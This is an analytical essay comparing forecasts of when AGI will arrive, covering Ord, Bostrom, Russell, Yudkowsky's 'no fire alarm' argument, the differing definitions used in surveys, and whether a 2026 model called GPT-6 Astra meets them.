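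The result was his best-known number for AI, a one in ten chance that unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human values) will cause an existential catastrophe in the next century. By this he meant human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's potential. *Critical review of The Precipice* notes that AI accounts for about ten of the roughly seventeen percentage points in his total estimate of existential risk. The calculation has two parts:

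chance of catastrophe = chance of AGI × chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives

With a 50% chance of AGI, Ord's total risk of 10% implies a 20% chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives. Halving the chance of AGI would halve the total risk to 5%, and making AGI certain would double it to 20%. Ord said that his risk estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, so the true figure might be anywhere from about 3% to 30%. A change to the timeline alone could not raise the total risk to 30%, because the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives would also have to be higher.

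Ord's "one in two" is also less precise than the survey behind it. By 2120, a century after his book, the combined forecast would give HLMI a probability well above 50% and full automation of labour a probability a little below 50%. His figure falls between the two, which is reasonable given that he knew how much the wording had affected the answers, though he may just have chosen a round number.

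In the Nautilus excerpt, he wrote that people who urge caution about AI agree that the timeframe to AGI is "decades, not years". This does not fit well with the 10% chance of AGI by 2025 that he cites elsewhere in the book.

*Critical review of The Precipice* objects to Ord relying on experts at all, because AI researchers have predicted their own field badly. Its examples are the inflated hopes for symbolic AI in the 1950s and 1960s, and for expert systems (programs built from hand-written rules) in the 1980s. This is a strong objection to trusting a forecast of a particular year, but a weaker one to Ord's estimate, because he needed only a rough probability for a whole century. The earlier predictions were mostly too optimistic, which is a reason to go somewhat below 50%, but doesn't show that the chance is small enough to ignore.

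### Tegmark, Walsh, Hanson and Shanahan

Tegmark gives no year of his own in *Life 3.0*. Choosing one would have meant claiming better judgement than many of the experts he had polled, and his sketches of possible futures didn't need a date. He could still have given a broad range even though the experts disagreed. Bostrom had similar evidence and said that human-level machine intelligence had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century.

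Walsh's only argument for 2062 was his survey's median, so his estimate is only as reliable as the survey. Shanahan did not give a date.

Hanson told IEEE Spectrum that AGI was about a century away with brain emulation and two to four centuries away without it. The longer range probably comes from his informal survey of researchers, many of whom said that twenty years of work had taken their subfield 5% or 10% of the way to human ability. At a constant pace, reaching human ability would take 400 years in total at 5% and 200 years at 10%. The weak point is the assumption of a constant pace, because a new method can make more progress in five years than the old ones did in twenty.

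### The estimates side by side

| Author | Statement | Event dated | Form of the estimate | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1998 and 2008 | A case for arrival by about 2033; later, less than a 50% chance by then | Superintelligence | An argument, then an upper limit on a probability | Hardware trend and expected progress in neuroscience |
| Bostrom, 2014 | More than a 10% chance of no arrival by 2100 | HLMI, if science continues undisturbed | A lower limit on the chance of late arrival | A poll, adjusted for researchers' poor record |
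| Shanahan, 2015 | None | Human-level AI and its aftermath | Scenarios without dates | Not applicable |
| Hanson, 2017 | About a century with emulations, two to four centuries without | Computers as capable as the brain | Two rough horizons | Past pace of progress, for the longer one |
| Tegmark, 2017 | Nobody knows | Human-level AI | No date | Disagreement among experts |
| Walsh, 2018 | Around 2062 | Machines as intelligent as people | A single year | Deference to his own poll |
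| Russell, 2019 | "Say eighty years" | Superintelligence | A rough horizon without a probability | Several missing breakthroughs |
| Ord, 2020 | About one in two in the coming century | AI that outperforms people at almost every task | A probability for a fixed period | Deference to expert opinion |

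## Why some authors urged action without a date

Several of these authors gave dates reluctantly, and their case for working on safety did not depend on those dates. In the preface to *Human Compatible*, Russell writes that nobody can predict exactly how AI will develop "or on what timeline", but that people must still plan for machines that far exceed them at making decisions. Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* didn't need a date either. Both thought safety work should start anyway, because it might take a long time and finishing late could be disastrous.

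### The bomb, the aliens and the chain reaction

Bostrom compared humanity to small children playing with a bomb. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* quotes the passage, in which the children have little idea when the bomb will go off but can hear "a faint ticking sound" if they hold it to an ear. A longer extract on the quotation site Quotewise adds that we are not ready for superintelligence and won't be for a long time. Calum Chace's *Book Review* quotes a later part, in which Bostrom says a sensible child would put the bomb down gently, back out of the room and find an adult. The comparison is misleading in one way, because superintelligence, unlike the bomb, doesn't exist yet and will exist only if people build it.

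Russell first used his own comparison in November 2013, in a talk to a mostly retired audience at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London. His five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future were everyone dying, everyone living forever, faster-than-light travel, a visit from superior aliens, and superintelligent AI, and he chose the last. He then asked the audience to imagine that the aliens had sent a message saying they would arrive in thirty to fifty years. He expected such a message to cause something worse than pandemonium, whereas he called the response to superintelligent AI "underwhelming". In a later talk, he presented the idea as an email exchange in which the aliens receive an out-of-office reply.

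The alien analogy is a good answer to anyone who thinks that thirty years' notice is a reason to do nothing, but in the analogy the aliens have said that they are coming. Nobody had such an assurance about superintelligence, and a quarter of the AAAI fellows in Etzioni's poll thought it would never arrive.

Russell's third illustration is the story of Rutherford and Szilard, which he had also told Ford. In the book, he uses it to argue for preparing, and notes that Szilard filed a secret patent for a reactor the year after his idea and that France issued the first patent for a nuclear weapon in 1939. Russell concludes that it is foolhardy to bet against human ingenuity when so much is at stake. He compares AI researchers who deny that their field will succeed to a bus driver who heads for a cliff and assures the passengers that the bus will run out of petrol first.

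A later chapter of *Human Compatible* adds that Szilard's idea came at the start of an arms race with Nazi Germany, which left no possibility of developing nuclear technology for the greater good. After his first successful laboratory demonstration, Szilard had little doubt that the world was "headed for grief". This part of the story seems more relevant to AI than the famous 16 hours. Physicists had several years between the idea and the bomb, but a few years may not be enough when governments are racing each other.

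### The argument and a worked example

Without the illustrations, the argument has four premises, though its supporters usually state only the first three:

1. Making advanced AI safe may take decades.
2. AGI may arrive before that work is complete.
3. Finishing too late would be far worse than starting too early.
4. Work done now will still be of some use when AGI arrives.

If all four are true, the work should start now. *Human Compatible* defends the first with the example of an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to begin, because nobody could predict how long a defence would take to build. NASA already works on asteroid defence, although no known asteroid poses a significant risk in the next hundred years.

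Suppose that safety work began in 2014, when *Superintelligence* came out, and needs 30 years, so that it ends in 2044. The chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) comes first depends on which survey one believes. The 2012–13 poll gave 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. With a straight line between those points, the chance by 2044 is

50% + 40% × (2044 − 2040) / (2075 − 2040) ≈ 55%

The 2016 survey gave 10% by 2025 and 50% by 2061, so the same method gives

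10% + 40% × (2044 − 2025) / (2061 − 2025) ≈ 31%

The table repeats the calculation for a later start and for faster work.

| Safety work | Ends in | Chance HLMI comes first, 2012–13 poll | Chance HLMI comes first, 2016 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begins in 2014, takes 30 years | 2044 | 55% | 31% |
| Begins in 2024, takes 30 years | 2054 | 66% | 42% |
| Begins in 2014, takes 20 years | 2034 | 37% | 20% |

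The surveys differ by twenty years on the date by which AGI is 50% likely, but under each of them, waiting ten years to act adds about 11 percentage points to the chance of being too late.

The two polls differ more in their implications for spending. If extra money could cut the work from 30 years to 20, it would lower the chance of being late by 18 percentage points on the 2012–13 figures and by 11 on the 2016 figures. A funder who trusted the earlier poll should therefore pay roughly 60% more for the same acceleration. Someone who will probably run out of time should also favour projects that are useful even if unfinished, such as ways to test and control systems similar to existing ones. Someone with about two chances in three of finishing can put more into basic theory and into training students who may not do their best work for another fifteen years.

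The third premise needs care. Let C be the cost of starting ten years early, L the loss if AGI arrives and nobody is ready, and s the chance that finished work would prevent that loss. Starting early is worthwhile if

C < 0.11 × s × L

If s is only 5%, an invented figure, the right-hand side is still about half a percent of L. When L is the future of humanity, that is far more than the salaries of a few hundred researchers. But a large enough L will justify almost any precaution against almost any imaginable disaster, so the argument is persuasive only if there is some evidence that AGI might come within the relevant period and that the research could help.

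The argument for acting without a date still depends on some assumptions about timelines. Someone who was certain that AGI would not arrive before 2100, and that safety work would take 30 years, could wait until 2070 without losing anything. Bostrom and Russell only had to deny that such certainty was reasonable, which is much easier than defending a particular year.

### The record of failed predictions

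These authors had good reason to avoid naming a date. In *Human Compatible*, Russell gives three reasons why he usually refuses to predict when superintelligence will arrive. Breakthroughs are unpredictable, machines will overtake people in one area after another without crossing a clear threshold, and earlier predictions have gone badly. In 1967, for instance, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. Other predictions were too pessimistic. Some experts had thought that no program would beat the best Go players until 2097, if ever, but AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, in 2016.

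*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the most systematic study of this record. It used a database of 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950, 95 of which included a timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each timeline to one year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. Of the 62 timelines from experts, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 (39%) of the 33 from journalists, writers and other non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

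Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that AI forecasters expect the technology to arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the joke seems unfair.

They explained the poor performance by arguing that experts are good at repetitive tasks with quick feedback, whereas AGI forecasters get no feedback. They also distinguished "grind" from insight. People can estimate fairly well how long a large amount of ordinary work will take, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from the nineteenth century. Forecasts that AI will arrive in the year computers become fast enough treat AI as grind, often without showing that it needs no new ideas.

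The study found that experts' predictions looked like non-experts' predictions and disagreed widely with one another, often by fifty years. It is often taken to prove that experts are no better than anyone else at predicting AI, but it couldn't quite prove this because most of the predicted dates were still in the future. The study allowed that experts might still turn out to be more accurate, and it treated the cluster of predictions at 16 to 25 years as only weak evidence of a preference for that range.

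Carrigan's *Two decades as the sweet spot for prognosticators of radical change* reproduces Bostrom's passage on why twenty years suits forecasters. In it, Bostrom also explains why shorter forecasts are riskier. A technology that will have a big impact in five or ten years is usually in limited use already, and one that will reshape the world in less than fifteen probably exists as a laboratory prototype. A forecaster who says "ten years" can therefore expect people to ask where the prototype is.

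### Yudkowsky on the missing fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long worked on aligning AGI with human values, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that there would be no clear sign that AGI was close. If so, people who distrusted date estimates could not wait for such a sign instead.

Yudkowsky began with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to fill out a questionnaire in a room that then began to fill with smoke. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but only 10% responded when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care. He concluded that people hold back because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone knows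 that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without embarrassment.

Eliezer Yudkowsky expected only ambiguous signs that AGI was near. Even the people closest to a breakthrough can fail to see it coming. By his account, Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he and his brother achieved it. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he supervised the first one. People outside the leading project know even less. Researchers also tend to judge how far away AGI is by how hard the work feels with their present tools. Yudkowsky thought this was a poor guide, because one graduate student could do in a week roughly what the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier.

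Yudkowsky had tested this at a conference where a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One suggested emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other was confident that programs would not score 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test common sense through ambiguous pronouns. The best result at the time was between 50% and 60%. A few months later a new paper reported about 70%, which didn't refute the prediction but came close.

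The historical examples have the same weakness as the Szilard story, since Yudkowsky picked people who were wrong shortly before a success. He conceded that people had also been saying "fifty years" about AGI sixty years earlier. One reader who expected AGI later than he did replied that seeing no sign of it in published research was at least weak evidence that it wasn't close.

Another reader of the essay gave the example of a 20-sided die. Someone who rolls it until a 1 comes up should expect 20 more rolls at the start, and still 20 more just before the 1 appears. Likewise, if AGI had a constant 5% chance of arriving each year, "twenty years away on average" would be the right forecast every year until it came. This is a weak defense of the forecasters in Armstrong and Sotala's database, because such a high constant chance is hard to square with the field's history. At 5% a year, sixty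 years without success would happen only about 5% of the time.

Yudkowsky also doubted that people who put the work off would ever start. In the early days of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he noticed that donors who planned to give "next year" often had the same plan a year later. He suggested that anyone who wanted to work on alignment later spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best scheme they could, and publish it even if it was bad.

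### The objections

*Human Compatible* quotes the best-known objection, Andrew Ng's remark that worrying about the risk is "like worrying about overpopulation on Mars". Russell replied that nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments were spending heavily on making AI more capable. He instead compared AI research to a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe, drink or eat there. His reply addresses the suggestion that the danger is far-fetched, but it doesn't answer a more serious version of Ng's point. Mars planners know that people need oxygen, but nobody in 2017 knew how an AGI would work, so it was hard to tell which safety research would be relevant.

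Yudkowsky answered that useful papers on alignment already existed, and that a researcher who found them worthless should spend two hours looking for something better before deciding that nothing was possible. That is a fair demand, but his own example of the work under way, getting a reinforcement learner to identify goals within its model of the world, shows the difficulty of doing this research before knowing what kind of system will be built. The systems that later made many people shorten their timelines were language models, which start by learning to predict text. Some of the early ideas carried over to them, though probably not all.

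Pacific Standard's *The Singularity Could Destroy Us All*, a review of Bostrom's book, took the objection further. It argued that a self-improving intelligence would be chaotic, so acting now was like trying to prevent a storm in a thousand years by stopping a butterfly from flapping its wings. Chace similarly worried that a superintelligence would soon outgrow its instructions, though he still thought Bostrom was right to take the prospect seriously. If either objection is correct, it counts against safety work at any date and gives no reason to expect better results from starting later.

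Rodney Brooks, who gave Ford an AGI estimate of 2200, criticized AI forecasts in a 2017 essay on the seven deadly sins of AI predictions. One sin was treating future AI as magic. If a technology is far enough beyond present understanding, nobody knows its limits, so nobody can refute a claim about what it will do. Another was imagining that a superintelligence would suddenly appear in an otherwise unchanged world. Brooks expected less capable and less dangerous machines to come first, which would give people time to adapt.

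Yudkowsky answered this kind of optimism by arguing that institutions that ignore a thirty-year warning will probably handle a five-year warning badly too. He called this the law of continued failure, but it is too strong as a law, since airlines and their regulators have learned a great deal from crashes. A reader of his essay gave a better reply. If AI needs three abilities to match people and acquires them one at a time, the first two may be far beyond human level by the time the third arrives, so the last step could be large. The disagreement with Brooks is mostly about how suddenly dangerous AI would appear and whether people would survive the early mistakes, so a later date for AGI would not settle it.

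Brooks's complaint about magic also applies to warnings without a date. If 2100 passes without AGI, someone who said only that it might come at any time can repeat the warning in 2101. Armstrong and Sotala preferred predictions that observation could contradict, because such predictions can eventually bring opponents to agree. Defenders can reply that a recommendation to prepare is more like insurance than a forecast, since a homeowner can insure a house without knowing when it will burn down. But insurers know how often houses burn, and nobody has such figures for AGI. Anyone who urges action without a date should therefore give at least a rough probability for some period, as Ord did, and say what evidence would lower it.

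### After the estimates shortened

The argument for acting without a date needed little revision when many forecasters moved their dates closer after 2020. Someone who had put off safety work because the experts' median was 2061 had lost years of preparation, while anyone who had followed Russell's advice had already started. Russell had founded a research centre at Berkeley in 2016 to work on the problem, and by 2020 the subject was more respectable. The Slate Star Codex review of *Human Compatible* treated the book as proof that top scientists now thought AI safety was worth writing about.

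Yudkowsky's prediction did fairly well. According to the explainer *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, AI has passed several milestones once proposed as alarms, including Go and the Turing test, without most people concluding that AGI was imminent. But he had also suggested that an AI that seemed smart in conversation would already be an AGI. After ChatGPT appeared, a reader commented on the essay that ChatGPT seemed smart in conversation and asked whether that made it an AGI. Many people would say no, so this sign came earlier than he expected.

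The public response was also stronger than Yudkowsky's essay implied. In March 2023, Russell and more than 30,000 others signed an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. Russell told Time that recent advances and scientists' warnings had made governments receptive, and that "humanity returned to the office". The signatories did not have to agree on when AGI would arrive, so the letter wasn't the alarm that Yudkowsky had said would never come. Still, many people decided at about the same time that it was acceptable to sound worried.

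The main drawback of undated advice was that it gave little help with planning. The examples used to illustrate it also suggested more time than the writers could promise. In Russell's examples, aliens would arrive in thirty to fifty years, and an asteroid was due fifty years after the book came out. A reader could accept the whole argument and still choose research that would take decades to produce results. In an interview with Time, Russell said it now felt much more likely that general-purpose AI would arrive before anyone had worked out how to make it safe.

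## What event is being dated

Forecasts of several different events are all called AGI timelines, so a forecaster can give an earlier date just by using a weaker definition of AGI, without changing her mind about the technology. The surveys of 2012–13 and 2016 both asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but the 2016 survey defined it much more strictly. On Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, one of the events requires a robot to assemble a model Ferrari.

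### The definitions in rough order of difficulty

Metaculus has two main questions about AGI. To count as "weakly general", a single system must pass a Turing test and correctly interpret at least 90% of a set of ambiguous pronouns. It must also reach the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, after seeing fewer than ten past papers, and explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. The "first general AI" question has harder criteria. The system must hold a two-hour conversation with judges trying to identify it as a machine, build a model car from written instructions, average 90% on exam questions from dozens of subjects, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

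The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, gives separate dates for several stages of progress, including the "automated coder", an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a project trying to build AGI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) uses a much harder standard, under which AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical.

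In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed the AI safety leaders attending, and 59 of them agreed to make their answers public. The organisers defined AGI as a system, or a collection of systems, that could automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy.

| Event | How much it must do | Human standard | Physical work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Weakly general" AI, Metaculus | Four fixed tests | A college-educated person | No |
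| Automated coder, AI Futures Project | All the coding at an AGI project | The project's own programmers | No |
| HLMI, 2012–13 | "most human professions" | "at least as well as a typical human" | Not stated |
| "First general AI", Metaculus | Four harder fixed tests | Varies by test | Yes, one test |
| Human-level machine intelligence, 2019 | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks | "the median human paid to do that task in 2019" | Yes |
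| AGI, survey of AI safety leaders, 2026 | "the vast majority (>90%) of roles" | "better and more cheaply than human workers" | Yes |
| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Every mainly non-physical occupation | A 90th-percentile professional | No |
| Full automation of labour, 2016 | "all occupations" | "better and more cheaply than human workers" | Yes |
| HLMI, 2016 | "every task" | "better and more cheaply than human workers" | Yes |

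The order of the middle definitions is debatable. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition leaves out plumbers but requires a machine to beat nine in ten lawyers, accountants and editors, so a machine could meet it before or after the 90%-of-roles definition.

The definition in the last row seems stricter than intended. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace and her colleagues explain that they wanted to capture what people usually mean by "human-level AI" or "general AI". But their wording requires far more than any human can do, since nobody is better than all other workers at everything.

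Two definitions don't fit in the table. Ford asked his interviewees about "human-level AI" without defining it, so each of them could have had a different row in mind. In 2016, Karnofsky defined "transformative AI" by its effects, as AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Ajeya Cotra, then his colleague at Open Philanthropy, later quantified this as roughly a tenfold increase in the growth rate of the world economy. Meeting this threshold depends on how widely a system is used as well as how capable it is, so a modest system that spreads quickly might meet it when a brilliant one that nobody is allowed to use would not.

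### Four ways the definitions differ

Whether the event is defined as machines doing most work or all work probably matters more than any other choice of definition. If machines must do every task, the date depends on the last task they master, which a 90% threshold would leave out along with the rest of the hardest tenth. In the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, raising the share of paid tasks from 90% to 99% moved the date at which the combined forecast reached 50% probability by 23 years.

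The definitions also differ in the human standard they set. Read literally, the 2012–13 definition is very easy to meet, because a typical human can't practise most professions, such as surgery. Müller and Bostrom presumably meant a typical member of each profession. Zhang and colleagues made this explicit by naming the median person paid to do the task. They also fixed the year as 2019, so that the target wouldn't move as people became more productive with the help of AI. The 2026 survey similarly specified the 2025 economy, so that newly invented jobs wouldn't push back the date of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's 90th percentile is much harder to reach than a median, particularly in fields where the best people are far better than average.

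Definitions that include physical work also depend on progress in robotics. The 2016 questionnaire, which AI Impacts reproduces, asked separately about folding laundry as fast as a clothing-shop employee and about a two-legged robot beating the fastest runners over five kilometres. High-level machine intelligence, as defined in 2016, would require folding laundry and much more. One respondent to the 2026 survey pointed out that over 10% of roles probably need a human-like body, including construction workers, barbers and restaurant servers. If so, even a perfect AI without robots would fail the 90% test. Another respondent said their dates would be one to three years earlier if only computer jobs counted. That gap is small compared with the decades between some other definitions, but it may only reflect this person's expectation that AI will speed up robotics.

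Finally, some definitions require only that somebody could build the machines. Grace and her colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". For the narrower tasks in the same survey, they counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could, if it chose, do it within a year. A milestone defined this way can pass without anyone noticing, whereas transformative AI changes the economy only when people use it.

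Ord thinks that forecasters should usually say when AI systems will exist, not when they could. In a July 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he imagined a forecaster who expects AGI by 2040, after which governments agree on a moratorium. When 2040 arrives without AGI, the forecaster can say that the world could have had it, and nobody can prove otherwise. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, defended "could", arguing that the first feasible date is the deadline for working out how to coordinate or to build AGI safely. Ord replied that safety researchers shouldn't treat that date as their deadline. If the world decides to wait, they get more time, and a slow but fundamental approach to alignment becomes more worthwhile. Both dates seem useful, but forecasters should say which one they are giving.

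### Attempts to settle the definition

*Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, replaced the single threshold with a scale. "Emerging" AGI is equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better across a wide range of non-physical tasks. "Competent" AGI reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" the 90th and "virtuoso" the 99th, while "superhuman" AGI beats everyone. Morris and colleagues rated the early version of ChatGPT as emerging. With this scale, two people can disagree about whether AGI has arrived and still agree on how good a system is. The scale works less well when a system's abilities are very uneven. If a model is a virtuoso at maths but only emerging at running a shop, its overall level depends on which tasks the assessor includes, and the paper does not provide a definitive list.

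*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses a psychological theory of human abilities to divide cognition into ten areas, such as reasoning, working memory and long-term memory storage, and gives each area 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%.

A score like this is easy to track over time, but the equal weights are hard to justify, and strengths in some areas can hide a complete failure in another. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, and an employee who forgot everything each evening would be close to useless in many jobs, however well they did in the other nine areas. Psychologists also developed the underlying theory for people, whose abilities tend to go together. Someone who does well on a written reasoning test can usually cope with an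 unfamiliar office, but nobody has shown that the same is true of a language model.

Ord prefers to leave the terms somewhat vague. He compares forecasters to hikers climbing a mountain that rises through the clouds, where AGI is the cloud and superintelligence is the clear air above it. The air gets hazy gradually, so nobody can say exactly when they enter the cloud, but later they all agree that they are above it. The two concepts are useful for planning from a distance, but less useful once AI development reaches that stage.

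Ord therefore forecasts transformative AI, which he defines a little differently from Karnofsky. Possible signs include AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, a doubling of the global rate of technological progress, or half of all people becoming permanently unemployable. A reader of his essay *Broad Timelines* objected on the Effective Altruism Forum that these signs are no clearer than AGI, since it is hard to tell, for example, whether people are permanently unemployable or just unemployed. Ord agreed that the signs are vague and might not appear together, but he couldn't think of a crisp definition that would also show how long people have left to influence the outcome. His definition seems precise enough for choosing a career, but too vague for settling a bet.

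### Whether GPT-6 Astra counts as AGI

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and said that it "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve without training. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 99.9% with supporting software that included features designed by OpenAI, and 62.7% with the standard software that the foundation uses to compare models. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Gary Marcus disputed that Astra is AGI, according to *AGI has arrived* (2026) in the Spanish newspaper Expansión.

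Astra clearly meets the definition of emerging AGI, as ChatGPT did three years earlier, but it just as clearly fails to meet several of the others. No combination of Astra and existing robots can do every task or every occupation better and more cheaply than people, so neither high-level machine intelligence in the 2016 sense nor full automation of labour has arrived. Astra doesn't meet the 90%-of-roles definition either, because too many jobs are manual. The world economy is not growing at anything like ten times its usual rate, so AI isn't yet transformative in Cotra's sense.

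Astra probably isn't an automated coder either. Three days after its release, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined research tasks under human direction. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. If OpenAI could replace its entire coding staff, it wouldn't need people to intervene so often.

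The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is harder to check, because nobody has tested Astra in every non-physical occupation. But a single failure would show that Astra doesn't meet it, and running a small business is a likely one. In an episode recorded in July, Wiblin described experiments with vending machine simulators, a group of AI agents that organise live events, and a real café and shop whose AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He concluded that models still struggled with complex, real-world tasks. These experiments predate Astra, so they are only indirect evidence about it, but going from struggling to beating nine in ten professionals in two months would be remarkable.

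Informed people disagree about whether the remaining definitions have been met. The 2012–13 definition is a close call if "most human professions" means desk jobs, and much less close if it includes manual ones. Müller and Bostrom thought that a machine meeting their definition would very likely pass a classic Turing test, but passing the test doesn't show that a machine meets the definition, since it could converse well and still be bad at accounting. Astra may well pass most of Metaculus's "weakly general" tests, but the rules require one system to pass all four under strict conditions, including a limit on how many past SAT papers it has seen. A model trained on much of the internet has almost certainly seen more than ten. Ford's interviewees could reasonably disagree today about whether human-level AI exists, because he never defined it for them.

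The argument over whether AGI had arrived started before Astra. In February 2026, an article in Nature argued that the best existing models already counted as AGI. Ord used a slightly stricter standard, but said in July that he couldn't prove that people who thought AGI had arrived were obviously wrong. He doubted it had because AI couldn't run a café profitably. By then, an OpenAI model had disproved a well-known conjecture about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Ord said that ten years earlier, people would have assumed that a machine capable of new mathematics could also manage a café.

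His explanation for the gap is that companies can train a model on maths and programming by letting it try a problem many times and rewarding correct answers, which a computer can check. Running a café also produces a clear result eventually, but a model might need 100,000 unprofitable attempts before it learned to do it well. If he is right, another excellent maths score would do little to settle whether Astra is AGI, and a year of competent work in an ordinary office job would be much better evidence. On present evidence, it seems more accurate to call Astra superhuman at some mental work and unreliable at other kinds than to call it AGI. But someone who never thought AGI had to be good at everything could accept that description and still consider Astra AGI.

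### Ord's fourteen errors

In the same interview, Ord went through fourteen mistakes people make about AGI timelines, including using the same words for very different events. Wiblin admitted that he used to talk about timelines to AGI and now often talks about timelines to recursive self-improvement, when AI systems do the work of improving AI. He said people who give dates without specifying the event can agree while thinking they disagree. Ord added that one person's dates can also differ from year to year because the person is dating a different event. He praised the AI Futures Project for publishing dates for about four versions of the question, so that readers can follow each one separately.

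Another of the fourteen mistakes is forecasting what could happen instead of what will. Two more concern uneven progress. People assume that abilities will arrive together, as they did with maths and cafés, and they confuse intelligence with capability. Ord compares a new superintelligent system to an exceptionally bright graduate. It might have more potential than any human, but it would still start in an entry-level job, because it wouldn't know a company's culture or have lived through a recession. He thinks reaching senior level could take from six months to twenty years, depending on the job. Such a system might therefore meet a definition based on raw intelligence many years before one based on occupations.

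Several errors come from trusting trends too much. Ord used to think AI was perhaps one benchmark away from human level, but whenever models mastered one ability, researchers found another to test, and he now wonders whether there could be ten more. He makes a similar point about the length of task AI can complete. People expected a big change at eight hours (a working day), then at forty (a working week), but nobody knows which length corresponds to AGI, so even a perfectly steady trend can't give a date. People also assume that spending and computing power will keep growing at the same rate, but part of the recent growth came from chipmakers switching production from phones to AI, which they can do only once.

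Ord thinks people misjudge AI research too, by treating it as just programming or as a series of small tweaks that each improve the score. Choosing the right experiment or inventing a new approach may be much harder to automate than either. Fluency can also make a model seem more capable than it is. He expects at least one blatant error in every hour of conversation with the best models, plus others that only a specialist would notice.

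The remaining errors are in handling uncertainty. People quote a single year and drop the range around it, and they dismiss experts who disagree. Politicians who hear "we don't know" may take it as permission to carry on as usual. Ord's example is a town beside a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for ten. The mayor needs an evacuation plan for the first possibility and should start building earthworks for the second. Finally, people try to avoid regret instead of doing the most good. Someone might reject a five-year project with ten times the impact of the alternative because AI could make it pointless, even though a 20% chance of that would still leave it eight times as valuable.

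About half of these errors make AGI seem closer than it is, so the list partly reflects Ord's own view that AGI could easily be more than ten years away. Someone who expects AGI sooner could write an equally long list, starting with the error Yudkowsky describes, in which researchers judge how far away AGI is by how hard their current work feels. Ord does say that people in governments and most other places make the bigger mistake of paying too little attention to the possibility of AGI arriving soon.

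### Comparing dates fairly

A change of definition can make timelines appear to shorten. In 2016, the combined forecast for full automation of labour reached 50% in 2138. In February 2026, the median AI safety leader gave 2033 for AGI. Both surveys used the phrase "better and more cheaply than human workers", so the 105-year difference could easily be mistaken for a change in expectations over the decade.

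Most of the 105-year gap between 2138 and 2033 could have causes other than a change in expectations. The 2138 date relies on fitted curves, while the 2033 date is the median of the years people named. The corresponding median in the 2016 survey was 2106, which reduces the gap to 73 years. The 2016 question also covered all occupations instead of 90% of roles. If that difference accounts for 23 years, as much as Gruetzemacher and colleagues found between 90% and 99% of tasks, 50 years remain. Some of those 50 years reflect the choice of respondents, since people who work on AI safety are more likely than other researchers to think that AGI is close. Only the rest is a real change in expectations, and these two surveys can't show how large it is.

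A stricter definition can also hide a shortened timeline. Suppose a forecaster said in 2016 that machines would match typical workers by 2045, and says in 2026 that they will outperform the best experts by 2045. Her date is the same, but if she thinks the step from typical to expert performance takes ten years, she now expects machines to match typical workers by 2035, ten years earlier than before.

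The safest comparison uses the same wording and the same people. Zhang and colleagues did this with 49 researchers from the 2016 survey, but the group was too small to show much. The next best comparison uses the same wording with a similar population. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) kept the 2016 definition of HLMI, including the instruction to ignore adoption, so a new definition can't explain why its combined 50% date of 2047 was thirteen years earlier than the date from the previous year's survey.

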